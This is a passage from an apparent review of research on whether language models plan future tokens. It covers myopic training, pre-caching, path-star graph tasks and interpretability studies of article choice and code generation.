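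The evidence for this is weaker than the GPT-2 result because these models were not trained from scratch. They had already been trained normally, and the experiment continued training each one with or without the signal from later words. A larger model may have had more pre-cached information to lose or needed more time to adjust, and either could widen the gap. The myopic versions may also have kept some of the preparation they had already learned, which would narrow it.

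Some earlier, informal runs avoid this problem. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2023), describes training four normal and four myopic models, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopic training reduced performance very little at the smallest size and more as the models grew. The trend is the same, but janus gives no figures and warns against treating the runs as strong evidence.

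Wu and colleagues also measured the two parts of the training signal in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The part from the immediate next token was larger throughout training. This is consistent with models mostly computing what they need to predict the next token, although a model can still learn something useful from a weaker signal.

All these models are small by the standards of 2026, and 64 tokens is only a few sentences, which is too short to show whether a model prepares for a conclusion several paragraphs away. Extrapolating the trend to current models would be a guess.

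### A third source of forward-looking features

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add circuit sharing to pre-caching and breadcrumbs as another way that seemingly forward-looking information can arise. Circuit sharing occurs because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position.

Suppose that at the fortieth token of a story, a model must predict whether the next word is "barked" or "shouted", which depends on whether the hero is a dog. Training adjusts the parameters so that they compute this fact at the fortieth token. The model uses the same parameters at the tenth token, so it may compute the fact there too, even if it makes no difference to the eleventh word. Finding the fact at the tenth token therefore doesn't show that the model is preparing for "barked".

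Rofin and colleagues make this precise by choosing one hidden state and splitting the training signal into three parts according to how it reaches the parameters. Two parts pass through that hidden state: direct learning, which comes from predicting the next token, and pre-caching, which comes from predicting later tokens. The third part, circuit sharing, bypasses the hidden state but still adjusts the parameters that compute it. The three parts add up exactly to the full signal.

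Myopic training blocks pre-caching but not circuit sharing. To block circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues gave the model one set of parameters for the beginning of a sequence and another for the rest. They tried both methods on two toy tasks. In each, a two-layer model receives ten random tokens and must then produce ten more according to a rule.

In the Majority task, the model has to output the most frequent token so far. During the random part, keeping track of that token doesn't help the model predict the next one. Models with both signals blocked had the weakest record of the most frequent token during this part, and restoring either signal made the record stronger. All the models still did the task with 96% to 100% accuracy.

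The other task, Conditioned Majority, requires predicting the token that most often came straight after "A". A natural solution is for the first layer to mark every token that follows an "A" and the second to count the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help predict the next random token, so the model has to make it for later use. Normal models reached at least 99% accuracy, while myopic models reached only 76%, whether or not circuit sharing was available. Circuit sharing can spread a calculation to other positions only if that calculation already helps predict the next token at some position.

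### Where an Othello network's knowledge of the board comes from

Rofin and colleagues then measured how much each kind of signal contributes to a feature. They trained a model, fit a probe for the feature, and trained the model again from the same starting point on the same data in the same order. At every step of the second run, they calculated how far each kind of signal moved the feature towards its final form, then added up these movements over the run.

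They applied this to OthelloGPT, a transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so a model could predict the next move without tracking who holds them, yet probes can partly recover this information. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each signal's contribution. The numbers have no natural unit, so only their signs and relative sizes matter.

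| Part of the signal | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning contributes nothing measurable to the model's knowledge of squares that do not affect the next move. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contribute, and circuit sharing probably contributes more, though the two intervals overlap slightly. A good part of this apparently forward-looking knowledge may therefore not come from any pressure to prepare for later moves. The result also helps explain why other researchers have found that OthelloGPT represents the board, but unreliably, because squares that don't affect the next move receive a weaker training signal.

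These intervals come from one small network and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. They do not measure how much the result would vary across training runs with different starting points. A myopic version of OthelloGPT trained less stably, performed worse, and represented the board much less well.

### Stories and code

Rofin and colleagues also trained very small language models on TinyStories, the collection of children's stories that Nguyen used. The normal models reached an average loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29. This gap of 0.76 isn't comparable to the one Wu and colleagues found with GPT-2, which was less than a sixth as large.

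Rofin and colleagues use different text and much smaller models than Wu and colleagues, and they also block the signal at a different point. Before attention reads an earlier hidden state, the model converts it into a key, which determines how relevant it is, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. Wu and colleagues block the signal before this conversion, so the parameters that create keys and values can still learn from later losses. Rofin and colleagues block it afterwards, so their myopic models receive almost no training in how to make earlier tokens readable to later positions. This may account for some of the larger gap.

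They conclude that generating coherent text requires pre-caching. Their evidence is the higher loss, which measures how well a model predicts text rather than how coherent its stories are.

Their results for individual features are more informative. Probes could identify parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in both kinds of model, and direct learning contributed more to these features than pre-caching did. The exception was a token's position in the original story, which the models had to infer from the content because they saw only 64-token extracts. In the two middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than direct learning did. The feature would be useful to a model working towards an ending, but it is only an estimate of the current position in the story.

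Retraining a large model to measure these contributions would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues used a substitute on Gemma 2, a Google model, in its version with 2 billion parameters. They switched off one feature at a single token, kept the rest of the text the same, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then calculated

Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the prediction of the next token).

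A high Q suggests that the feature mainly serves later tokens. The measure detects only influence that passes through hidden states, because the text itself does not change.

Q varied widely across about 14,500 features. For a feature that responds to the word "An", Q was 0.011, so nearly all the effect was on the next token. For a feature that responds to class and method definitions in code, Q was about 13,700. Features related to code, mathematics or the structure of text were especially common at both extremes. This makes sense for code, where an opening line may determine what must appear much later in the program. Because Q describes only the finished model, it can't show which signal created a feature during training.

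### One hidden state for two purposes

If a hidden state must both predict the next token and store information for later, the two purposes may compete for limited space. Wu and colleagues found only a small improvement of 0.02 when GPT-2's hidden states no longer had to serve later tokens, which suggests that any competition is mild. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested for this competition in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* by building a transformer that keeps the two purposes apart.

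After every input token, their model takes an extra step to predict the next token. Later positions can always read the hidden states from the input steps, but they can read those from the prediction steps only for the next 64 tokens. The input steps can therefore specialise in storing information. Measurements of the training signal confirmed this. Losses on later tokens influenced the input steps more than they influenced an ordinary transformer's hidden states, and they influenced the prediction steps less.

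The new design had a lower loss at all five sizes tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and 0.068 at 1.7 billion. But the extra step also gives the model more computation, which could lower the loss by itself. Monea and colleagues therefore trained a control model that takes the same extra step but uses it for both purposes. The control's loss was lower than the ordinary transformer's by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest.

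Separating the two purposes gives an improvement of about 0.02 beyond that from the extra computation, and this figure hardly changes from the smallest model to the largest. The conflict seems to be real but small. Monea and colleagues emphasise that their model's advantage over the ordinary transformer grows with scale, but the control's advantage grows by about the same amount, so there is little reason to think that the conflict gets worse in larger models. Most of these results come from single training runs, all on the same collection of text. Three runs per design at one of the smaller sizes supported the ranking.

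### Why pre-caching is not yet planning

In the clearest examples of pre-caching, the model stores information about earlier tokens. In the artificial task, it stores the sine of a number it has already received. In the other example, it records at the token after "A" that the previous token was "A". Later positions need this information, but it doesn't represent a later word or outcome, so it isn't a goal representation.

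Rofin and colleagues found some evidence that, in Gemma 2, preparing for later words is largely separate from holding information that predicts them. They trained a simple probe to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, then checked which of the model's features it relied on. The probe tended to rely on features with a low Q, which mostly affect the next token, whereas it should have favoured features with a high Q if pre-caching were the main source of its predictions. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and conclude that the ability to predict later tokens does not come from implicit planning.

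That conclusion is probably too broad. The experiment measures a general tendency across thousands of features in varied text. If the model planned only occasionally, such as when it had to find a rhyme, averaging could easily hide the effect. Still, the result gives another reason not to treat a successful probe as proof of planning.

A model can also have a goal representation without pre-caching, as in the accountant example. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the case of predicting a strong chess move, which may require working out how the opponent will reply several moves later. All of that work helps predict the next token, so myopic training would still reward it. The size of the myopia gap therefore doesn't show whether a model plans in this way.

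Ordinary training on existing text also gives a model no incentive to steer towards an ending that is easier for it to write, because the text is fixed and the model's choices cannot affect what comes next. A reader noted in a comment under the same post that this changed with o1, which OpenAI trained partly by rewarding its written reasoning. In that kind of training, the tokens a model chooses become part of its later input and can affect whether it succeeds. None of the experiments with myopic training included such rewards.

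Even with the signal from later words, a model may not learn to prepare for them. Monea and colleagues note that next-token training can fail on tasks where one step is hard and the rest are easy, and a path-finding puzzle is the best-known example.

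## A path-finding task that next-word training fails to teach

The chain rule shows that a perfect next-token predictor has to take possible endings into account. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) works out how much each ending should count. It compares the predictor with an energy-based model, which gives one score to a complete text and makes higher-scoring texts more probable. Such a model takes endings into account by design because it scores the whole text at once, but sampling from it is very hard.

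Suppose that the score of a text is the sum of a score for each of its tokens. The two models give every text the same probability when

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y), with V(s) = log Σ exp q(s, y′),

where the sum runs over every possible next token y′. Here s is the text so far, y is a candidate for the next token, and s + y is the text with that token added. The next-token predictor gives the candidate a score q, and its probability is proportional to exp q. The number r is what the token itself adds to the score of the whole text. V sums up the possible futures: it is the logarithm of a total to which every possible continuation contributes the exponential of its remaining score. If y ends the text, the V term drops out.

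In the accountant example, suppose that "an" and "a" each add 0 to the score and that the text ends after the noun. The only noun that can follow "an" is "accountant", which scores ln 7. The nouns that can follow "a" are "bookkeeper", which scores ln 2, and "cashier", which scores 0. Then V is ln 7 after "an" and ln (2 + 1), or ln 3, after "a". The predictor should choose "an" with probability 7/(7 + 3), or 0.7. Because the two articles score the same, the preference for "an" comes entirely from V.

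The result assumes that the predictor can assign any score in any context and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. No program could compute V by listing continuations, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Training doesn't require such a list, because a predictor that matched its training text perfectly would already have the right V in its scores. But a real network has to approximate V from the earlier text alone, and Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence doesn't account for approximation or training errors. Their experiments confirmed the equivalence only on tiny models with small vocabularies and short sequences.

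### One right arm among several

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task on which training falls far short of that ideal. In a path-star graph, several arms of equal length extend from one start node, and each node is labelled with a random number. The model receives the edges (pairs of neighbouring nodes) in shuffled order, along with the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It has to write the path from the start to the goal.

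Suppose five arms of four nodes each leave node 40, the goal is 17, and the correct path is 40, 8, 63, 22, 17. The prompt lists 20 edges, with "63 22", "40 8", "22 17" and "8 63" scattered among the edges of the other arms. The path is easy to find by working backwards from 17. Only 22 has an edge to 17, only 63 has an edge to 22, and only 8 has an edge to 63, so the first step must be from 40 to 8.

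Five edges leave node 40, so a model that has only learned to follow edges forwards has to guess which one to take. After that, it follows its chosen arm to the end without a mistake, because every later node has only one outgoing edge. It therefore finds the correct path 20% of the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models: a small transformer from scratch, a large GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, a network with a different design. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. On graphs with d arms, every model found the path about 1/d of the time, as often as guessing would. Yet the models fitted nearly all their training graphs perfectly, so they had presumably memorised the first nodes of those graphs without learning how to find them.

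The task tests the third sense of "local", the absence of a goal representation, because a model can choose 8 reliably only if it has worked out where that arm ends. It doesn't test for myopic computation, because tracing the arm helps predict the next token and so would be just as useful to a myopic model.

### How seeing the correct answers gets in the way

During ordinary training, a language model learns to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, rather than from its own output. This is called teacher forcing. When the model in the example has to predict 22, it has already been given 63, so it only needs to look up the edge "63 22" in the prompt. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

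To check that the models used it, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as the first step. The models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was a graph with 20 arms, where the models struggled to fit even the training data.

The models go wrong at the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, accuracy hardly fell even on paths of length 40. This differs from the problem raised in a more familiar objection to next-token prediction, that small errors accumulate, so a 1% chance of error per token becomes an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens.

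The shortcut also scores well during training. With five arms, it predicts the first node after the start correctly a fifth of the time and the other three perfectly, for an average accuracy of 80%. Its loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, on the first node and about 0 on the rest. A model that could trace the arm would have a loss near 0 on all four, so the next-token objective still rewards planning. Blondel and colleagues make this argument in direct reply to Bachmann and Nagarajan, attributing the limitation to the difficulty of reaching the lowest loss rather than to the objective itself.

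The shortcut makes that lowest loss harder to reach because it removes the training signal that the later nodes would otherwise provide. If the model had to predict 22 without seeing 63, it would have to learn to step back once from the goal. Predicting 63 without seeing 8 would teach it to step back twice. Edge-following gets these nodes right without any backward steps, so tracing the arm lowers the loss only at the first node, and only when every step is correct. One wrong step leads elsewhere in the graph, and the answer is then no better than a guess. If there were ten candidate operations for each of three steps, only one of the 1,000 combinations might work, and the number of combinations would grow exponentially with the length of the arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan extend this claim to other tasks, though their argument is informal. They also note that the search could be much shorter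 for a model already biased toward repeating the same operation at every step.

Reversing the path removes the difficulty. The model then writes 17, 22, 63, 8, 40, and at each step only one edge leads into the current node. Even the models trained from scratch could learn this version.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained models with the earlier nodes of the answer replaced by identical dummy tokens, so that the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. This made the task so hard that in most cases the models could not fit even the training graphs, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task and solved new examples. The nodes nearest the goal became accurate first, as would be expected if the model was learning to work backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a model that succeeds in this way must have the whole path in its hidden states before it produces the first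 node.

### Architecture, supervision or the task

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) changed parts of the experiment separately to see which ones caused the failure. The table gives the percentage of 11 training runs that learned each version. The first five rows use a standard transformer, and the last row uses a network in which every position can attend to every other, including later ones.

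| Version | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path written backwards | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first node required | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edges in order within each arm, goal given before the graph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Larger model, goal first, each graph repeated with another goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger model with two-way attention, each graph repeated with another goal | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |

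A model trained to write only the first node still fails, even though it has no later nodes from which to learn the shortcut. The first node is therefore hard to learn without additional supervision, and the shortcut hurts indirectly by using up supervision that might have helped.

Keeping each arm's edges in order makes the task easy, partly because the first node then appears at a fixed distance before the goal in the prompt. The model can find that node by position, without tracing the path.

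Frydenlund also found that models overfit. With 100 possible labels and five arms, his formula gives more than 10⁴¹ possible problems, so a training set almost never contains the same graph with two different goals. A model can therefore fit the data using accidental associations between labels. Repeating each graph with another goal reduced the overfitting, but the standard transformer still failed to learn the task.

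A network with two-way attention did solve the task, although it also trained with some of the path's nodes hidden. Another design, trained the same way but with separate networks for the graph and the path, succeeded far less often, so the architecture seems to matter. The task is still not impossible for a standard transformer. Frydenlund proved this by writing a solution in RASP, a programming language whose programs correspond to transformers. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training can find them.

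In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund did get standard transformers to learn the task. He generated new graphs throughout training, to prevent memorisation, and used no more labels than there were nodes. Ordinary training still failed, even on graphs with nine nodes. He then found several changes that worked on small graphs:

- hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier tokens
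- training the model to rank all the remaining nodes in order, as well as predicting the next one
- training on branching trees and testing on stars
- using any node on the arm as the goal, or varying the length of the arms

The last of these is the most revealing. The model needs one backward step to find 8 if the goal is 63, two if it is 22, and three if it is 17, so it can learn parts of the harder problems from the easier ones. The model still sees the correct earlier nodes during training, so the edge-following shortcut works as well as before. Frydenlund concludes that the model must be able to learn the task in smaller pieces, and that preventing the shortcut isn't essential.

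He also questions whether the task is about planning at all. In another experiment, the model had to list the first and last nodes of every arm in matching pairs before writing the path. This involves no choice between arms, yet only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could identify the nodes at each end but couldn't match them, which suggests the hard part is rebuilding an arm from shuffled edges. However, rebuilding the arms differs little from planning in this task, because a model that has done it has almost nothing left to decide.

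All the successful changes worked less well as Frydenlund added arms or made them longer, and he tested at most five arms. His results refute the claim that next-token training cannot teach the task, but they don't show whether it can teach the task on larger graphs.

### Training that looks further ahead

Other researchers have changed the training objective to make a model represent more of the future. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) adds a second network that reads the end of a sequence backwards. The system learns to predict both the token that follows a beginning and the token that precedes an ending. On a star graph, predicting the preceding node is the backward step that ordinary training fails to teach, and the model solved the path-finding task that models with standard training could not.

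The researchers also tried ordinary training with an intermediate node as the goal, but it failed. When Frydenlund later tried this with the original set-up, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, so the researchers could easily have missed the effect if they did only a few runs.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) instead trains a transformer to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token. It uses Bachmann and Nagarajan's fixed set of 200,000 graphs, whereas the belief-state experiments generated new graphs for every training step. The paper attributes the belief-state model's weaker results in its comparison, relative to those earlier experiments, to this difference. It suggests that predicting hidden states helps a model find a general solution from limited data, but describes the evidence as inconclusive.

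An endless supply of new graphs therefore seems to explain part of the belief-state model's success, but it can't explain all of it, because Frydenlund's ordinary models failed with new graphs too. But he got ordinary models to learn the task just by varying the goals, so a good score on path-star graphs is weak evidence that a new architecture plans better in general. Frydenlund argues that researchers shouldn't use the task to compare architectures.

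### From graphs to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects storytelling. In their example, a hero's friend turns against him and later reveals that he was a double agent who failed on purpose. A writer has to decide on the secret before writing the betrayal. A model trained on the story predicts the revelation after it has been given the betrayal, so it can use simple deduction and may never learn to plan the revelation in advance. When it writes its own stories, it would then add arbitrary twists and make up explanations afterwards.

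They did not test this conjecture. They also acknowledged that they had not shown the failure in very large models, and that it might not extend to ordinary text generation.

There are reasons to doubt that this failure extends far beyond the task. In a path-star graph, every node after the first follows with certainty from the one before, and every problem in a training set requires the same number of backward steps. Ordinary text contains dependencies at many distances, from an article that depends on the next noun to a betrayal that depends on a secret revealed chapters later. The short ones might provide the easier practice that Frydenlund's models needed. This is an inference from his results, and no experiment here tests it on text. The inference is also weaker for long stories than for single sentences, because his methods worked less well as the distance grew.

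The task shows that smooth continuation is poor evidence of a plan. With five arms, a model that only follows edges makes no errors after its first choice, but it ends at the wrong node 80% of the time because it has to guess which arm to take.

Many recent models can also avoid the difficulty by reasoning in writing before they answer. A model could write the arm backwards from the goal, as in the easy version of the task, and then reverse it. That would be explicit planning, so success would not show that the model could find the path in its activations alone. Training by reward removes the shortcut in a different way, because a network that learns a puzzle such as Sokoban from its own attempts has no correct earlier moves to follow.

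## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun, and writing lines of code

In a path-star graph, a model has to trace a whole arm before it can take the first step. Choosing between "a" and "an" before reaching the noun is a much easier problem of the same kind, and it requires about the shortest plan that researchers can test. It tests whether a model has a goal representation, but not whether its computation is myopic.

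Hanna and Ameisen built three tasks of this type for Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. Each prompt leads towards a particular word, and a shorter word before it has to agree with that word.

| Task | Prompts | Example | Next word | Later word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | 458 | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| is/are | 360 | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
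| el/la (Spanish "the") | 411 | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is") | el | pulpo ("octopus") |

They measured recall, which for "an" is the share of prompts requiring "an" where the model predicts it. Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", as would a predictor based only on how common each article is. Recall for "an" rose at 4 billion parameters and again at 8 billion, but passed 0.8 only at 14 billion.

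The verb task was easier. The two smallest models failed when the answer was "is", and the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, but models with 8 billion or more parameters were always right. In Spanish, recall of "la", the less common article in the set, improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6.

The small models could do the subtraction in the verb task, but they failed because they didn't use the answer to choose the verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, by contrast, tended to write "1" after a wrongly supplied "is", even when the subtraction gave another answer.

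### From features to a circuit

Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that represent the noun, because high recall doesn't show that a model uses the noun to choose the article. They used transcoders, which replace the feed-forward part of each layer. The transcoders for Qwen3 have 163,840 features per layer, far more than the number of dimensions in a hidden state, so unrelated concepts are less likely to share a feature.

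A feature circuit is a diagram of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the next token. Hanna and Ameisen build it in four steps.

1. They replace the feed-forward part of every layer with its transcoder. A transcoder is never exact, so they add back its error on this prompt, and the new network then gives the same output as the original.
2. They hold two things fixed at their values for this prompt: how much attention each position pays to the others, and the factors that rescale the hidden states. Each feature's input then becomes a simple weighted sum of what comes before it.
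3. They start from the most probable next tokens and work backwards. The direct effect of feature s on feature t is zₛ × wₛₜ, where zₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is a weight determined by the parts held fixed.
4. They remove the features and connections with little influence, label the remaining features by hand, and group those with similar meanings.

The effects are exact only while attention stays fixed, so the circuit cannot explain why the model attended to one word more than another.

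The circuit for "an" in the 14-billion-parameter model comes from the prompt "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The first sentence establishes the format. At the final "is", features for accountants and accounting are active. They activate features that promote "acc", the beginning of "accountant", even though an article has to come first. The "acc" features then activate features that promote the right article, which raise the probability of "an". The accounting features also respond to the word "accountant" in other contexts, so they aren't specific to planning and seem simply to represent the word.

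### Deleting and strengthening the noun

To test the circuits on many prompts, Hanna and Ameisen used a rule to choose which features to change. They selected any feature that was active at the final "is" and either promoted the expected noun or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

They then set these features to zero on prompts the model had answered correctly. Performance fell, but only where the answer was "an". On prompts the model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five. This greatly improved performance on "an" and again did almost nothing for "a". In the control, zeroing the same number of randomly chosen active features occasionally lowered performance, but strengthening them didn't improve it.

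The difference between the articles makes sense if "a" is the default. About 77% of the nouns in the set take "a", so a model can choose the right article for them without using any information about the noun. It needs that information only to choose "an" instead. Almost all the evidence for planning therefore comes from the nouns that take "an".

Strengthening the noun features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests they have much of the same mechanism but don't always activate it. Far more noun features were active when these models correctly chose "an" than when they failed to. The 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases, and the two smallest models had hardly any. The Spanish prompts also activated few noun features, and changing those had little effect. Some of these features responded to the English word for the noun, which has no grammatical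 gender and so can't indicate whether to write "el" or "la".

### Two other explanations

The "accountant" feature might directly make "an" more likely. Each feature adds a vector to the hidden state, and this one's vector could resemble the vector that promotes "an". Combined with a general mechanism that promotes both articles after "is", that would be enough to favour the right one. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while freezing all the others, so that only direct effects remained. Deleting the noun features now did less harm, and strengthening them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote the article.

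They also strengthened the noun features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. The models often produced the noun but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence against a built-in link from noun to article, and suggests that the noun features affect the article only where the sentence already needs one.

Direct effects matter more in Chinese, where a measure word comes between a number and a noun, as "head" does in "four head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences with different measure words and replaced the noun features in one sentence with those from another. The measure word changed to match in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. Direct effects alone produced about half as many changes, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

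A second explanation is that the model stores "an accountant" as a single phrase and is starting to write it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", which is much less likely to be stored as a unit. This is reasonable, but "there is 1" could itself be a familiar phrase. They also found that when they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun 30% to 40% of the time, so the noun doesn't depend entirely on the phrase it would normally belong to.

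The circuits don't show which property of the noun affects the choice of article. In English, the choice depends on the noun's opening sound rather than its first letter, as in "an hour". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) found that the part of a noun's representation that encodes this sound causally affects the article. The paper hypothesizes that the model first anticipates the noun and then uses its sound to choose the article.

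### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested the same choice without transcoders in a wider range of models, 23 in all, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most came in both a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions.

The questions had paired answers that need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart" or "an elephant" and "a whale". For each noun, the researchers averaged the hidden states from 13 questions to calculate the steering vector, then tested it on five more. Each pair also had seven neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

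They tried adding the vector at the last word of the question, at the question mark, and at the line break after it, and kept the position and layer that worked best. The last word was usually the best position, though the question mark was better for some models.

Steering made the target noun more common in the answers, and the article changed with it. When Maar and colleagues steered a question about an eye towards "heart", for example, "a" became more frequent and "an" less so. They report this pattern in all 23 models. When a question strongly suggested one noun, however, the other noun appeared far less often, even with steering, than in answers to questions about it. The researchers think the model holds the planned answer at several positions and layers, so changing it at one of them is not enough to replace it.

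In each pair, one noun takes "an" and the other takes "a", so the steering vector could carry information about the article as well as the noun. Steering would then change both words even if the model never used the noun to choose the article.

A smaller experiment on Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, partly addresses this. The questions had the form "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answers began "Now there". Steering from 3 towards 1 changed the number in only 9% of answers overall, but on the keys question it produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the verb can't have caused the change in the number. The vector must have carried information about the answer itself.

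But steering the other way, from 1 towards 3, changed the verb in 53% of answers and never changed the number. We would expect this if the vector could affect the verb without replacing the planned answer. Each answer also had only ten test questions, so a single question like the one about keys could account for nearly two-thirds of the 9% average. Maar and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

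### One billion parameters or fourteen

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning begins in models with 1 billion parameters, whereas Hanna and Ameisen found reliable success only at 14 billion. Much of the disagreement arises because Hanna and Ameisen counted how often the model's prediction was the correct article, while Maar and colleagues measured how far steering shifted the frequencies of the two articles. If a planned noun raises a small model's probability of "an" from 10% to 30%, the model still predicts "a", so its recall of "an" remains zero, but "an" appears three times as often in sampled answers.

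The prompts also differed. Hanna and Ameisen put one randomly chosen example before each prompt, and about three-quarters of these examples would have used "a". Maar and colleagues always used the same two examples, one with "a bicycle" and one with "an airplane", which may have weakened the preference for "a". They also kept only questions that at least two of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters could answer.

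Steering can also produce an effect that a model wouldn't show without it. A 1-billion-parameter model's response to an added vector shows that information about the answer can influence its choice of "a" or "an", but not that the model normally has enough of that information to overcome its default. The two results are therefore compatible, and Maar and colleagues describe planning as weaker in small models, which is consistent with Hanna and Ameisen.

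Hanna and Ameisen suggest that model size matters because planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent the coming word and learn how to prepare for it in each kind of context, so it may first exhaust simpler ways to reduce its loss. Teacher forcing may also delay planning, because a model that would have written "a" still receives the correct "an" when it learns to predict "accountant".

### Planning and improvising in code

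The article "a" or "an" comes just before its noun phrase, but in a computer program the token that matters might come many tokens later. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure that works over any distance. They applied it to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using features from sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders are similar to transcoders, but they reconstruct their input activations instead of predicting a layer's output from its input.

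A feature counts as evidence of planning if it meets two criteria. The first, future-token encoding, requires that a token the model writes later be among the top few tokens the feature promotes. The second, precursor influence, requires three changes when the researchers suppress the feature and let the model continue. The next token must change, at least one token between it and the future token must change, and the future token must disappear from the output. If a feature promotes the future token but affects the output only immediately before that token, the researchers call this improvisation.

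They leave a case undecided if the future token already appears in the prompt, because the model may just be copying it. They also leave a case undecided if suppression turns the output into nonsense.

Testing everything would take too long. The model has 26 layers with 16,384 features each, so 100 tokens of text give about 43 million combinations of feature and position. The procedure narrows these down:

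- It finds a set of 20,000 to 30,000 combinations that is enough to recover at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token.
- It keeps those that promote a future token and groups the ones at the same layer and position that promote the same token. A group has about 50 members on average.
- It suppresses each group at several strengths and checks for precursor influence.
- For groups that pass, it works backwards to find the earliest point at which suppression still removes the future token.
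- It checks whether the remaining features matter only just before their token, which would indicate improvisation.

Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned model could solve. They labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. They found no clear rule for which problems the model would plan. It could switch between planning and improvisation from one token to the next.

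In one of the planning cases, the model has to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. It writes `sorted(marks` and continues with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where `1` means the second item because Python counts from zero. Features that promote "1" are active before the model writes the comma. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead, so its code returned the list in the wrong order.

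The comma does seem to depend on these features, but they may not represent a plan. Closing the bracket removes the "1" automatically, since the expression that would have contained it never begins. Any disturbance that replaced the comma with a bracket would therefore give the same result, and Nainani and colleagues report no control with random features. The earliest feature is also in the first layer, at the word "sorted", before the model has done much processing of the problem, so it may reflect little more than an association between sorting and "1".

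### Before and after instruction tuning

The base version of the model solved all 11 of the improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, the chance of all six being planning problems would have been about 1.3%. But the planning problems may have been harder, and the researchers had chosen all 24 because the instruction-tuned version could solve them.

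The base model's failures show how planning can go wrong. One problem asks for the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Both the base and instruction-tuned models had features promoting the "2" in this formula, but the base model also had features promoting a minus sign, and it wrote the incorrect 1 + 2(n − 1). Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. Another problem asks for the largest number that a list of digits can form. The instruction-tuned model planned to sort the digits, while the base model planned to use "max" and never sorted them.

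Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. The tetrahedral problem result supports this well, because the base model already had both the right and the wrong target. Whether tuning generally helps is less clear. Maar and colleagues found stronger steering effects in instruction-tuned models on neutral questions. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, however, base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters had better recall of "an" than their instruction-tuned counterparts, but did worse on "is". They attribute this to the training data, since the "is" task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

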